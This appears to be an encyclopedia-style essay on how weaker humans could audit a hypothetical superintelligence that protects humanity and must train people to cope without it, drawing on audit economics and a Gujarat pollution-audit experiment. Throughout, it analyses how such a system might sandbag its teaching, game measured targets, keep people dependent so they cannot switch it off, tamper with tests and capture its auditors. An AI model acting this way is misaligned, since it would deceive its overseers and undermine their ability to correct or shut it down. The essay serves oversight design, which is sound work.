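# Independent auditing of a superintelligence that runs human training

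## What is to be audited, and why it is hard

Independent auditing of a superintelligence that runs human training is a hypothetical problem in AI governance. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose one such system, the guardian, protects humanity from catastrophes such as pandemics and wars. A second order, the training mandate, requires it to keep people able to live and govern themselves if it fails or if they switch it off. The guardian carries out the mandate by teaching, and it also produces most of the records anyone could use to judge its teaching. The problem is how people far less capable than the guardian could find out whether it does what they ordered.

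No such system exists in 2026, but some of its parts do: AI tutors teach languages and mathematics, some testing companies use AI to write and mark questions, and outside organisations examine AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found faults that the developers then fixed, although most outside assessments still rely on public information. Claims about the guardian itself rest on argument and on analogy with much weaker systems and human institutions.

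### Why a protector would have to teach

A guardian that everyone depends on is a single point of failure. If it alone can run the power grid and the supply of medicines, any serious fault in it will disrupt both. People would also be unable to switch it off in practice, because doing so would kill many of them. The training mandate protects people against such faults and keeps shutdown a practical option.

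The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the underlying decline "human enfeeblement" in 2019. According to *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026), Russell feared that people would hand over more and more work until they no longer knew how to maintain their own civilisation, like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks Russell's account omits a worse danger, that people could stop caring enough to take part. A population that knows how to restart a power station but doesn't care enough to do it is not much safer than one that never learned how.

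According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), enfeeblement comes through countless small decisions to delegate, each sensible on its own. People may also lose the ability to recognise bad advice, which makes the decline hard for them to notice. There are already hints of this among experts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that AI models drive, and that he himself barely looks at raw code. This is one person's testimony, but he works where delegation to AI has gone furthest.

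*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposed agreed measures of literacy, numeracy, attention span, working memory and interpersonal skill, so that people would notice a widespread decline. This remedy depends on somebody trustworthy taking the measurements, but in the guardian's world the guardian takes them.

### What the guardian controls

The guardian writes the curricula, supplies the tutors, runs the simulators, sets the exams and keeps the records. Suppose it reports that 94 per cent of its trainee engineers can, without AI help, restart an electricity grid after a total blackout. Most power stations need outside power to start, so engineers have to bring the grid back in stages from the few that do not.

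| What the guardian controls | What it decides | How the 94 per cent could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Curricula | Which faults and procedures trainees study | The course omits a restart with the telephone network down |
| Tutors | How much help each trainee gets | Tutors hint until the trainee succeeds, then log an unaided success |
| Simulators | How the imaginary grid behaves | The simulated grid forgives errors that would trip a real one |
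| Exams | The questions, the marking and the pass mark | Tutors drill trainees on the questions that the exam will contain |
| Records | Whom to count and what to keep | Trainees who gave up disappear from the total |

An auditor who doubts the exam can check the simulator logs and then the transcripts of lessons, but the same system produces all three, so their agreement proves very little. The auditor also can't easily wait for a real blackout to see how the engineers cope, because news of the blackout may come through the guardian too. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that sketches a future in which people stay in charge of superintelligent AI, assumes that AI mediates what people know of the outside world. One character, Charlie, has the job of questioning AIs about their work and giving them feedback. The essay concedes that an AI that meant to deceive Charlie would succeed,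 and it relies on other AIs to catch the deception.

### Audit, evaluation and supervision

In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system, and may be part of an audit. Day-to-day supervision means watching a system at work, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "system monitoring", and stepping in when something goes wrong. A school has all three. The teacher marks tests, the head teacher looks in on lessons, and an outside inspector checks whether the marks can be trusted and whether the school does what the law requires. The guardian can do the teacher's job and most of the head teacher's, but it cannot audit itself.

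Four more terms come up at every stage of the problem.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. Researchers mostly study it in AI models that hide a skill during tests, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way in its detection experiments. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a skill during tests from holding back effort on work that safety depends on. A guardian that taught worse than it could would be doing the latter.

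Hollow compliance means following the letter of the mandate and meeting its measured targets without people gaining the ability it was meant to secure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency to pursue a numerical target at the expense of what it stands for. Sandbagging can lead to hollow compliance, but so can a teacher working hard at the wrong thing.

Auditor capture occurs when an auditor comes to serve the party it audits, or to see things only as that party does. Political scientists have long described something similar in regulators who end up working for the industry they regulate. The guardian could capture its auditors without bribing them, because it may have taught them everything they know about grids, exams and auditing.

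Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tested the idea in four games and found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, which is discouraging for overseeing a superintelligence.

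### How training goes hollow without hostility

Hollow compliance can happen without the AI plotting it. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and still places the whole species under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for a person who cannot. People lose their skills because asking the AI keeps giving better results than deciding for themselves. Krook also holds that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, a strong premise that many people would dispute. The training mandate can be justified without that premise, by the possibility that the guardian fails.

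A well-meaning guardian might judge the training wasteful. Let *p* be the probability that the guardian fails in a given generation, *L* the number of lives lost if it fails and people are unprepared, and *c* the number of lifetimes spent preparing them. Training is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*. If the guardian puts *p* at one in a billion and *L* at ten billion, the expected loss is ten lives. A course that takes a thousand hours from each of five billion adults uses up about seven million lifetimes. On those figures the course is not worthwhile, and the arithmetic is correct. The weak point is *p*, because the guardian supplies it, and people ordered the training for the case in which the guardian is wrong about itself. A candid guardian would present its calculation to the people who gave the order, but one that has learned to satisfy orders with little effort might trim the course down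 to whatever the reports measure.

Protecting people can also get in the way of training them. The best way to rehearse for a blackout is to shut down part of a real grid and let trainees restart it, but patients may die if the trainees make mistakes. Teaching thousands of people to fight an engineered pandemic means teaching all of them about dangerous pathogens. A guardian whose first duty is to prevent deaths has a defensible reason to cancel each such exercise. If it cancels enough of them, trainees will not have practised for the emergencies that the mandate was written for.

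A tutor's kindness would do similar damage. Learning to cope alone involves confusion, boredom and failure, and a tutor that can end a trainee's frustration with one hint will often want to. Rousse distinguishes catering to people, which means giving them what they ask for now, from caring for them, which sometimes means refusing, and thinks present AI systems overwhelmingly cater. Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers learned a new programming library. AI use impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, although nobody in the study wanted them to learn less, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. The experiments show that help can displace learning, but they covered only adults, one library and today's assistants, so we can't infer from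 them how much learning a far better tutor would displace.

Finally, the guardian might read its mandate literally. If told to ensure that nine adults in ten pass a resilience exam, it might achieve that pass rate without making people more resilient. A superintelligence would understand what people meant by the instruction, but it might not act for that purpose, just as a tax adviser can understand the purpose of a tax law and still help clients get around it.

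The hostile explanation is simpler. A guardian that wants to stay in power benefits from being irreplaceable, because people who cannot survive without it cannot credibly threaten to switch it off. It would deliberately teach below its ability while keeping tidy records and reporting high pass rates and contented trainees. The kind guardian and the literal-minded one might submit the same reports.

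Auditors therefore cannot infer the guardian's motive from the record. They do not need to know it to answer the main question, which is whether people can cope, but it matters once they have found a failure. A guardian that made an honest misjudgement will correct its course when the auditors explain the failure, but a hostile one will learn from the same explanation what they can detect. Auditors who do not know which kind they face have to be careful about how much of their method they reveal.

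### Why a sincere guardian needs an audit too

Even if the guardian is sincere, competent and entirely devoted to the mandate, people have no way of knowing it. Suppose they think the training is 80 per cent likely to work, and the guardian reports success. A guardian with a hollow programme would send the same report, so their estimate should stay at 80 per cent. A thousand more such reports should not change it either.

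An independent test can move the figure. Imagine one that a working programme would pass 95 times in 100 and a hollow one 20 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the training works to

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95,

and a failure lowers it to 0.20. The inputs are invented, but evidence helps only to the extent that good and hollow training would produce it at different rates, and reports under the guardian's control may not differ at all.

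The sincere guardian has its own interest in such a test, because without one people might switch off a good guardian out of mere suspicion. Brundage and colleagues similarly point out that favourable audit evidence can clear a company that behaved responsibly. A sincere guardian could also be mistaken in believing that its simulators resemble the world. A reader commenting on *What Success Might Look Like* argues that even if someone aligns a superintelligence with human wishes, people should keep as much oversight as they can, in case the alignment is slightly wrong.

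With present methods, an audit could probably not achieve much against a guardian that is determined to deceive. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance and judge the upper two not yet feasible, even for companies that humans run. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level. An audit of the guardian has better prospects against waste, excessive caution, kindness and literalism, where nobody is working to defeat it. This would still be useful, because those causes are enough to leave people helpless.

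### The order of the audit

An audit begins with a standard. The standard may set what people must be able to do without the guardian (an outcome standard) or require the guardian to train them as well as it can (an effort standard), and it must be precise enough that auditors can tell when it has not been met. The public then needs auditors whom the guardian did not choose and cannot win over. These auditors will be too slow and too few to work alone, so they must decide which AI systems may help them and how much to trust those systems. With that help, they gather evidence that the guardian did not produce. They test people without the guardian or its tools. Because no test can stage a real catastrophe, they also check whether the simulators they use are realistic. They look for withheld effort last, because that requires comparing what people learned with what the guardian could have taught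 them.

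## Writing a standard that can be tested

An order that the guardian keep people able to live without it is too vague to audit. Two auditors could watch the same engineers at work and disagree about whether the guardian had obeyed, because nobody has specified how able people must be, at what, or for how long. A standard specifies these in advance. People could write an outcome standard, an effort standard, or a process standard, which sets requirements for what the guardian does, such as how many hours it teaches. Which of the three they choose largely determines whether auditors weaker than the guardian can do their job.

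### A region of two million people

For example, the standard for a region of two million people could require residents to be able to run the water supply, power grid, food supply and hospitals for twelve months without the guardian. Engineers, farmers and doctors would list 100 critical tasks, 25 for each service, such as disinfecting drinking water, restarting the grid after a blackout and keeping an intensive care ward running on generators. A task would count as learned when enough residents can do it, without AI help, to keep the service running.

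In an invented example, the guardian could teach residents 90 of the tasks in the hours they have agreed to give. The drafters set the threshold at 60, and the guardian teaches 65.

| Quantity | Tasks | Who can find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tasks | 100 | Anyone who reads the list |
| Tasks the guardian could teach | 90 | Perhaps only the guardian |
| Tasks residents can do unaided | 65 | Auditors, by testing residents |
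| Threshold | 60 | Anyone who reads the standard |

The guardian passes on outcome by 65 − 60 = 5 tasks and falls 90 − 65 = 25 short on effort. The auditors see only the 65 and the 60. They know the attainable level is at least 65, since residents have reached it, and at most 100, so the shortfall in effort is between 0 and 35. If the guardian tells them that nobody could have taught more than 67 tasks, their measurements would not contradict the claim.

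A bare count also allows residents to reach 65 by learning all 25 water tasks, all 25 power tasks, 15 food tasks and nothing about hospitals, so the standard needs a minimum for each service. A minimum of 15 tasks in each still adds up to 60, and the guardian meets that too if residents have learned 17 water tasks and 16 in each of the other services. A few tasks should be compulsory, such as disinfecting water, because residents who can't do that risk cholera however many other skills they have.

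### What an auditor must know

A process standard might require each trainee to receive 600 hours of lessons and cover every module on a syllabus. Auditors can check whether the lessons took place by sitting in on some and asking trainees about others. This is fairly easy and gives early warning, because auditors can notice missed lessons years before they could notice a shortage of engineers. But to infer ability from hours, auditors would also need to know how much trainees learn in an hour, which depends on the guardian's skill and good faith.

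To test an outcome standard, auditors need a list of tasks, a definition of success for each and a group of residents they chose themselves. They do not need to understand how the guardian taught. They measure human performance, which people already know how to judge and which stays within the human range however clever the teacher was. For many tasks, the auditor does not have to be as skilled as the trainee, because a laboratory can count the bacteria in a water sample and a meter can show whether a restarted grid is stable. The guardian's superiority doesn't help it pass off helpless residents as capable ones unless it interferes with the measurement, for example by leaking questions, secretly helping candidates or tampering with instruments.

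Such interference is a serious danger, and nobody can test twelve months of survival in an afternoon. But these are problems of security and sampling, which auditors can work on without knowing how well the guardian could have taught. In this sense, a weak auditor can, in principle, check an outcome.

An effort standard requires knowledge that auditors lack. Let *A* be the number of tasks the guardian could have taught and *D* the number residents can do, so that the shortfall is *A* − *D*. Auditors can measure *D* by testing residents. But *A* depends on lessons that nobody gave, and designing them would have taken a mind far better at it than any human. Human teachers' results give a lower bound on *A*, but if those teachers get comparable residents to 40 tasks, that bound is below the 65 already reached. Auditors can also estimate *A* indirectly, though every method is less dependable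 than an exam. *A* also has no fixed value until the standard states a budget of time and resources. Residents might learn all 100 tasks with twenty years of full-time study. They might do it sooner with the guardian's whole attention, but the guardian would then neglect its watch for pandemics.

Dropping the effort standard would still be a mistake. The outcome standard lets the guardian leave 25 teachable tasks untaught, and some of them might save thousands of lives in the ninth month. People can impose the duty even if auditors cannot certify compliance with it as they certify a pass.

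### The customer who cannot judge the repair

A driver whose car starts again after a repair can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only some oil. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such goods and services credence goods. As Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, buyers can observe how much they benefited from the purchase, but even afterwards they can't judge whether the quality they got was the quality they needed.

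Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a simple model. A customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment fixes, or a major one, which only an expensive treatment fixes. The expert can tell which it is. A sufficient treatment is worth *v* to the customer and an insufficient one is worth nothing. The customer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment, including the one where he gets the expensive treatment for a minor problem, such as a new engine when his car only needed oil. He discovers that he got the wrong treatment only when he has a major problem and gets the cheap treatment, because the car still doesn't run.

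Residents of a region with a working guardian would be satisfied in all four cases. The guardian supplies everyone with water and power, so undertrained residents discover the fault in their training only when the guardian fails. This makes training harder to judge than a car repair. It is closer to organic food, an example that Dulleck and colleagues take from a different branch of the literature. Buyers of organic food know what they want but can't observe what they got or what good it did.

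The model is not pessimistic about experts in general. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts serve customers honestly under three conditions:

- Customers are alike in their likely needs and in how much they value a cure (homogeneity).
- A customer who gets a diagnosis has to accept treatment from the same expert (commitment).
- Either the expert cannot provide an insufficient treatment (liability), or the customer can check which treatment he received (verifiability).

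Prices can then keep the garage honest. Suppose customers can check the treatment, and a cheap repair costs the garage 100 euros and an expensive one 500. If the garage adds 50 to each, it earns the same either way and has no reason to choose the wrong repair. If it added 50 to one and 150 to the other, it would always recommend the one with the larger margin. Customers can see this from the price list, so the garage earns the most by setting equal margins. Under liability alone, a single price for both repairs has the same effect. In this model, even a garage with no competitors is honest, although it keeps all the gains from the trade.

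The guardian automatically meets the commitment condition, because people have no other superintelligence to turn to. The homogeneity condition does not hold, since one region drinks from wells and another from a desalination plant. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that no real market strictly meets this condition. They show that a lone seller with varied customers may diagnose some carefully and sell others a standard treatment without a proper diagnosis. The equivalent here would be one national syllabus for regions with different waterworks.

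Liability and verifiability correspond closely to the kinds of standard. A process standard provides a form of verifiability, because people can check which lessons they received, though not whether they needed them. An outcome standard creates a form of liability, because it forbids the guardian from leaving people below a set level of ability. An effort standard that nobody can check provides neither. With neither protection, the expert in the model always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers foresee this and stay away unless a cure is worth a great deal to them, but people who depend on the guardian cannot.

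The theory suggests that liability or verifiability would do equally well. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers under sixteen combinations of rules. Liability was crucial to efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided insufficient quality. This favours outcome standards over process standards, and it counts against the hope that rival AI tutors would keep one another honest. But the experimenters built liability into the rules, so a liable seller could not provide insufficient quality. Their result therefore shows the value of perfect liability, and nobody knows how to impose that on a superintelligence.

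People usually enforce liability after the damage, by suing or refusing to pay. But the damage from poor training comes once the guardian has failed, when there is nothing left to penalise. Penalties would therefore have to be based on tests of residents while the guardian still works.

The guardian also has no price list, so something else would have to make it indifferent between teaching 65 tasks and teaching 90. If it teaches too little because lessons use computing power that it wants for pandemic defence, people could reserve computers for teaching alone. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a model by the economist Winand Emons in which a similar arrangement works for a monopolist. Customers see that she has installed enough capacity to treat everyone properly at no further cost, and they trust her because she gains nothing by doing less. Reserving computers would not solve the problem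 if the guardian wants people to stay dependent, because it would then gain by teaching less.

Customers who know the subject seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors and their families may differ from other people in ways besides medical knowledge, but the finding is a reason for a region to keep some water engineers who did not learn everything from the guardian.

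### When effort follows the measure

An outcome standard measures some abilities and omits others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens to work that isn't measured. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested in the exam.

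In a simple version of the model, an agent spends effort *t*₁ on a measured task and *t*₂ on an unmeasured one. The agent's cost, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total, so an extra hour adds the same cost on either task. The employer pays α for each unit of measured performance and cannot reward unmeasured work. If α is above zero, only hours on the measured task earn this reward, so *t*₂ falls to zero. If the employer gets no benefit when *t*₂ = 0, it does best to set α = 0 and pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure.

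Some of the region's essential work is of this sort. When diesel runs short in the fourth month, somebody has to decide which hospital wards to close and persuade the patients' families to accept it. No list of 100 tasks covers that well. If passing earns the guardian something it wants, such as fewer inspections, the guardian has a reason to spend less effort teaching judgement and cooperation and more teaching the listed tasks. Teaching to the test is a related danger, which depends on how auditors design the exams. A threshold of 60 tasks also gives the guardian no reason to teach more than 60, except as a margin against bad luck in the exam, which would explain why it stops at 65.

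The fixed wage works in the model because the agent will do some work without extra pay and does not mind how it divides that work, so it follows instructions. A sincere guardian meets both conditions. When agent and employer share the same objective, the model gives the best possible result without incentives, and the standard would serve only to inform people. But a hostile guardian meets neither condition, and if people stopped rewarding it for measured teaching, they might get no teaching. Whether they can safely stop depends on the guardian's goodwill, which they cannot observe. The model also assumes that pay rises linearly with the measure, whereas a threshold gives the whole reward at once, so the model's exact results do not carry over to the guardian.

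Liability looks essential in the economics of credence goods, but in the multitask model, penalties attached to a measure draw effort away from everything else. The region can reduce this conflict by penalising only a failure to reach the floor of 15 tasks in each service, and by giving some of the unmeasured teaching to somebody else. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the work that is easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. The guardian could drill residents in restarting pumps while human teachers ran the exercises in rationing and public argument. The human teachers would be less skilled than the guardian, but the region would keep some teachers of its own. Reserving computers for teaching also fits the model, in which an agent's other activities should be tightly restricted where performance is hard to measure.

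### Who sets the threshold

Suppose the standard requires 60 tasks but the region needs 75 to get through the year. The guardian passes, the auditors certify it, and people die in the outage. This could easily happen if the drafters asked the guardian how much training would be enough, and they would be tempted to ask, because it knows the grid better than they do. A guardian that wanted to save effort would suggest a low number, and a kind one might do the same because it dislikes watching people fail. Patients face a similar conflict of interest when the doctor who prescribes their medicine also sells it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention separating doctors from pharmacies as a remedy, although the fear there is too much treatment rather than too little.

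The drafters can start from needs instead. If each resident must have 15 litres of safe water a day, the region has to supply 30 million litres, and engineers can work back from that to the pumps, chemicals, staff and skills required. Old manuals and staffing records also help, because people ran waterworks and hospitals before the guardian existed. They are much less useful if the guardian has rebuilt the waterworks to a design that only it understands. The standard should therefore cover equipment as well as people, because simple pumps may help a region more than better engineers.

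Raising the threshold each year to whatever the guardian last delivered may not recover the missing 25 tasks, because a guardian that anticipated the increases would deliver 61.

A deeper objection is that people may lack the concepts to specify what they need. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have got humans to serve them on the ants' terms. In one scenario, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, because ants understand both, but never study disease, so they cannot stop an infection that destroys the colonies. In another, the humans understand the infection but may only give the ants information, and the ants cannot understand the explanation. If the humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away but cannot develop an antifungal. Water, power, food and hospitals might be the human equivalents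 of bridges and anteaters. The guardian could be protecting people from a hazard that no engineer has a concept of, and the list of 100 tasks would include no defence against it.

This is a bigger problem for an effort standard than for an outcome standard. To judge effort, auditors would have to recognise the best possible teaching, including methods that no human has thought of. An outcome standard concerns what people can do unaided, which human concepts can mostly describe. The exception is a rule that people can follow without understanding it, as sailors ate citrus fruit against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. The guardian could teach such a rule, but the drafters would not know to require it. They could ask the guardian to fill the gaps with whatever people would want if they understood more, but in practice the guardian would then be writing its own standard. Conitzer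 considers what ants would want if they understood more, and doubts that the question has a meaning.

The force of the objection depends on how far the guardian surpasses people. Conitzer allows that people could still contribute usefully to decisions if the guardian understood each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. He doubts that the gap would be so small, partly because physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. The comparison with ants illustrates a large gap but isn't evidence of its size. People at least have the concepts for ordinary waterworks, because they invented them.

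### When the learners are unwilling

A shortfall may also have little to do with the teaching. Suppose a later test finds that residents can do only 55 tasks, and the guardian says that half the trainees stopped attending. This may well be true, since people who expect the guardian to look after them forever have little reason to learn pump maintenance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out the same weakness in long warranties on repairs. The item may break for reasons unrelated to the repair, and an owner who gets full compensation has no incentive to take care of it.

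Auditors can report the outcome before deciding who is to blame, because a region at 55 tasks isn't ready, whoever is at fault. Penalties are harder to get right. A guardian penalized for every absent trainee has a reason to bully or manipulate people into attending. But if absences excuse it, a guardian that wants to teach less has a reason to make its lessons dull.

To separate the two causes, auditors could choose residents at random and pay them well to attend the ordinary lessons. If the paid group learns 85 tasks, unwillingness explains most of the shortfall, and if it learns only 57, the teaching is the more likely cause. The comparison fails if the guardian finds out whom the auditors are paying, because it could teach those residents better than the rest. It would probably find out, since it talks to them every day.

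## Appointing auditors and preventing their capture

The guardian also talks to the auditors every day, unless somebody arranges otherwise. It may have taught them to read, and it runs the economy that their salaries come from. Before appointing auditors, people need to know who would pay each candidate, what the candidate could find out alone, and what information it would have to get from the guardian.

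### Five candidates

| Candidate | Who appoints and pays it | What it can know | What it depends on the guardian for |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | The government appoints it and taxpayers fund it | The region's own waterworks, grid and hospitals, which it has legal power to enter | Staff training, official records and a working economy to tax |
| International inspectorate | Member states appoint and fund it under a treaty | How one region's results compare with another's | Travel, translation and protection of the member states |
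| Private auditors | Usually the audited party, though a public fund could do both | Testing methods from other industries | Future business, if the guardian chooses them |
| Citizens' panel | A lottery picks its members and a public fund pays them | What the lessons are like and whether neighbours can do everyday tasks | Explanations of anything technical |
| Body schooled outside the guardian's system | A human-run trust with its own endowment | What human teachers and old books can teach | Physical safety and details of equipment that the guardian has redesigned |

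It is hard to leave the regulator out of an audit, because normally only the regulator can order a hospital to admit auditors. But ministers who have told voters that the training works will not welcome an official's finding that it doesn't. An international inspectorate avoids this problem if foreign governments have nothing to lose from such a finding. But a superintelligence that protects all of humanity protects those governments too, so they may have something to lose.

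A citizens' panel is hard to corrupt in advance because nobody knows who will serve, provided that people draw the lots with dice in a public hall and not on the guardian's computers. Its members would know less about power grids than the other candidates would. The candidates could share the work, with the panel drawing the names of residents to test, separately schooled engineers testing them, and the regulator publishing and enforcing the result. AI systems could also serve as auditors, but they have their own weaknesses.

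### The Gujarat experiment

Private auditors usually work for the party they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, and many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

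The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditors reported.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and typically ten days later. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
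- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of being back-checked, the chance that nobody repeats any of an auditor's ten falsified readings is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

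Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors at these plants had reported that 7 per cent of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. In the auditors' reports, 73 per cent of these readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

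The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, but some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39 per cent of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or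 cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The changes also seem to depend on one another, because a flat fee does little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and an auditor whom nobody checks can collect the fee and invent the readings.

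### What a second visit could measure

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a college could visit the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and measure nearly the same thing. Some of the guardian's work could be checked the same way. If an auditor reports that residents of a town can disinfect water, a second team can ask them to disinfect some again and count the bacteria.

Unlike chimneys, people learn from a test, and the guardian could coach them before the second visit. The second team should therefore test different residents from the same town, but then two honest teams can get different results by chance. Suppose one team tests 100 residents and passes 65, and another tests 100 and passes 55. If both are honest, a gap at least that large will still occur about one time in seven. With 1,000 residents in each sample, chance would almost never produce the same percentage-point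 gap. A region that wants to catch dishonest auditors therefore has to pay for large samples.

The Gujarat method suits an outcome standard, but it is almost useless for an effort standard because a second visit cannot measure lessons that were never given.

The engineering colleges also had to be independent of the auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which would weaken the results. If the guardian educated both groups, they could miss the same fault without colluding.

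Another way to test auditors is to secretly change what they should report and see whether their reports change. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this idea, which came from the economist David Rahman. A shop owner, for example, could slip an extra $20 into the till and see whether the cashier declares it. In Gujarat the test would have meant encouraging plants to pollute, which the researchers thought impractical. With the guardian it would be harmless. Organisers could send ten volunteers into the exam with instructions to fail, and would have reason to doubt an auditor who passed them all. They would have to recruit the volunteers without the guardian's knowledge, in case it warned the auditor.

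### Money and careers

In the traditional theory of capture, regulators go easy on an industry because they benefit from doing so. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists several ways this can happen without bribes: an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funds, firms may support legislators who then press the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. One of his examples is the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking agency that was funded partly by fees from the banks it supervised and seemed to attract them by promising light regulation. It let the bank IndyMac backdate new capital to look sounder than it was.

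The guardian could have influence over auditors without paying them. If it allocates hospital places, an auditor with a sick child has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it has never favoured a friendly auditor. Flat pay from a public pool, fixed years ahead, would stop the guardian from influencing auditors through their wages. Medical care and housing would also need fixed rules that the guardian cannot bend. This protection costs money, although perhaps not much relative to what is at stake. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300.

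To remove career incentives, people could give auditors a single long term and a good pension, and ban them from later jobs under the guardian. But this wastes experience, since an auditor who needs two years to understand a region's waterworks spends a third of a six-year term learning. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must learn about a complicated client. Term limits are also weak on their own. Gujarat had its three-year limit throughout, but plants still chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors get hired.

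### Too much information

An honest auditor with nothing to gain can still lose control of an audit if it receives more material than it can handle. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes this problem in American environmental rule-making. The law requires agencies to consider every submission but doesn't limit their length. Companies with large technical and legal staffs overwhelm officials with comments, memoranda and petitions. Poorer groups can no longer afford to follow the argument and drop out, so officials hear mostly from one side. Wagner calls this information capture and argues that it affects even officials who are determined to resist it, and that it can happen without anyone intending it.

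A sincere guardian could capture its auditors just by reporting thoroughly. If 200 auditors each read 40 pages an hour for 1,500 hours a year, together they read 12 million pages a year. A guardian that teaches two million residents could easily send more than that in truthful, relevant lesson records, and the auditors would have to ask it which pages mattered.

Wagner's remedies include making participants condense what they submit, appointing advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part, and letting officials draft rules before interested parties can influence them. Auditors could draw up their test plan before opening the guardian's files, then limit the guardian to 200 pages of evidence. But the guardian would then choose what goes into those pages, and could blame the limit for anything it left out. Auditors can reduce that risk by requesting specific records, preferably chosen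 at random, but they will sometimes miss a document that would have changed their minds. Wagner also proposes setting powerful parties against one another so that each exposes the other's unnecessary material, but the guardian has no human rival that could do this.

### Coming to think like the guardian

Kwak himself is concerned about regulators who sincerely adopt the industry's view. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American agencies loosened rules on banks, and officials could plausibly argue that free markets would make credit cheaper. Kwak thinks people absorb such beliefs partly from those around them. According to a summary of his account in ProMarket, a website on business and politics, regulators are more likely to accept positions from people who they see as members of their own group, who have higher status, or who are in their social networks.

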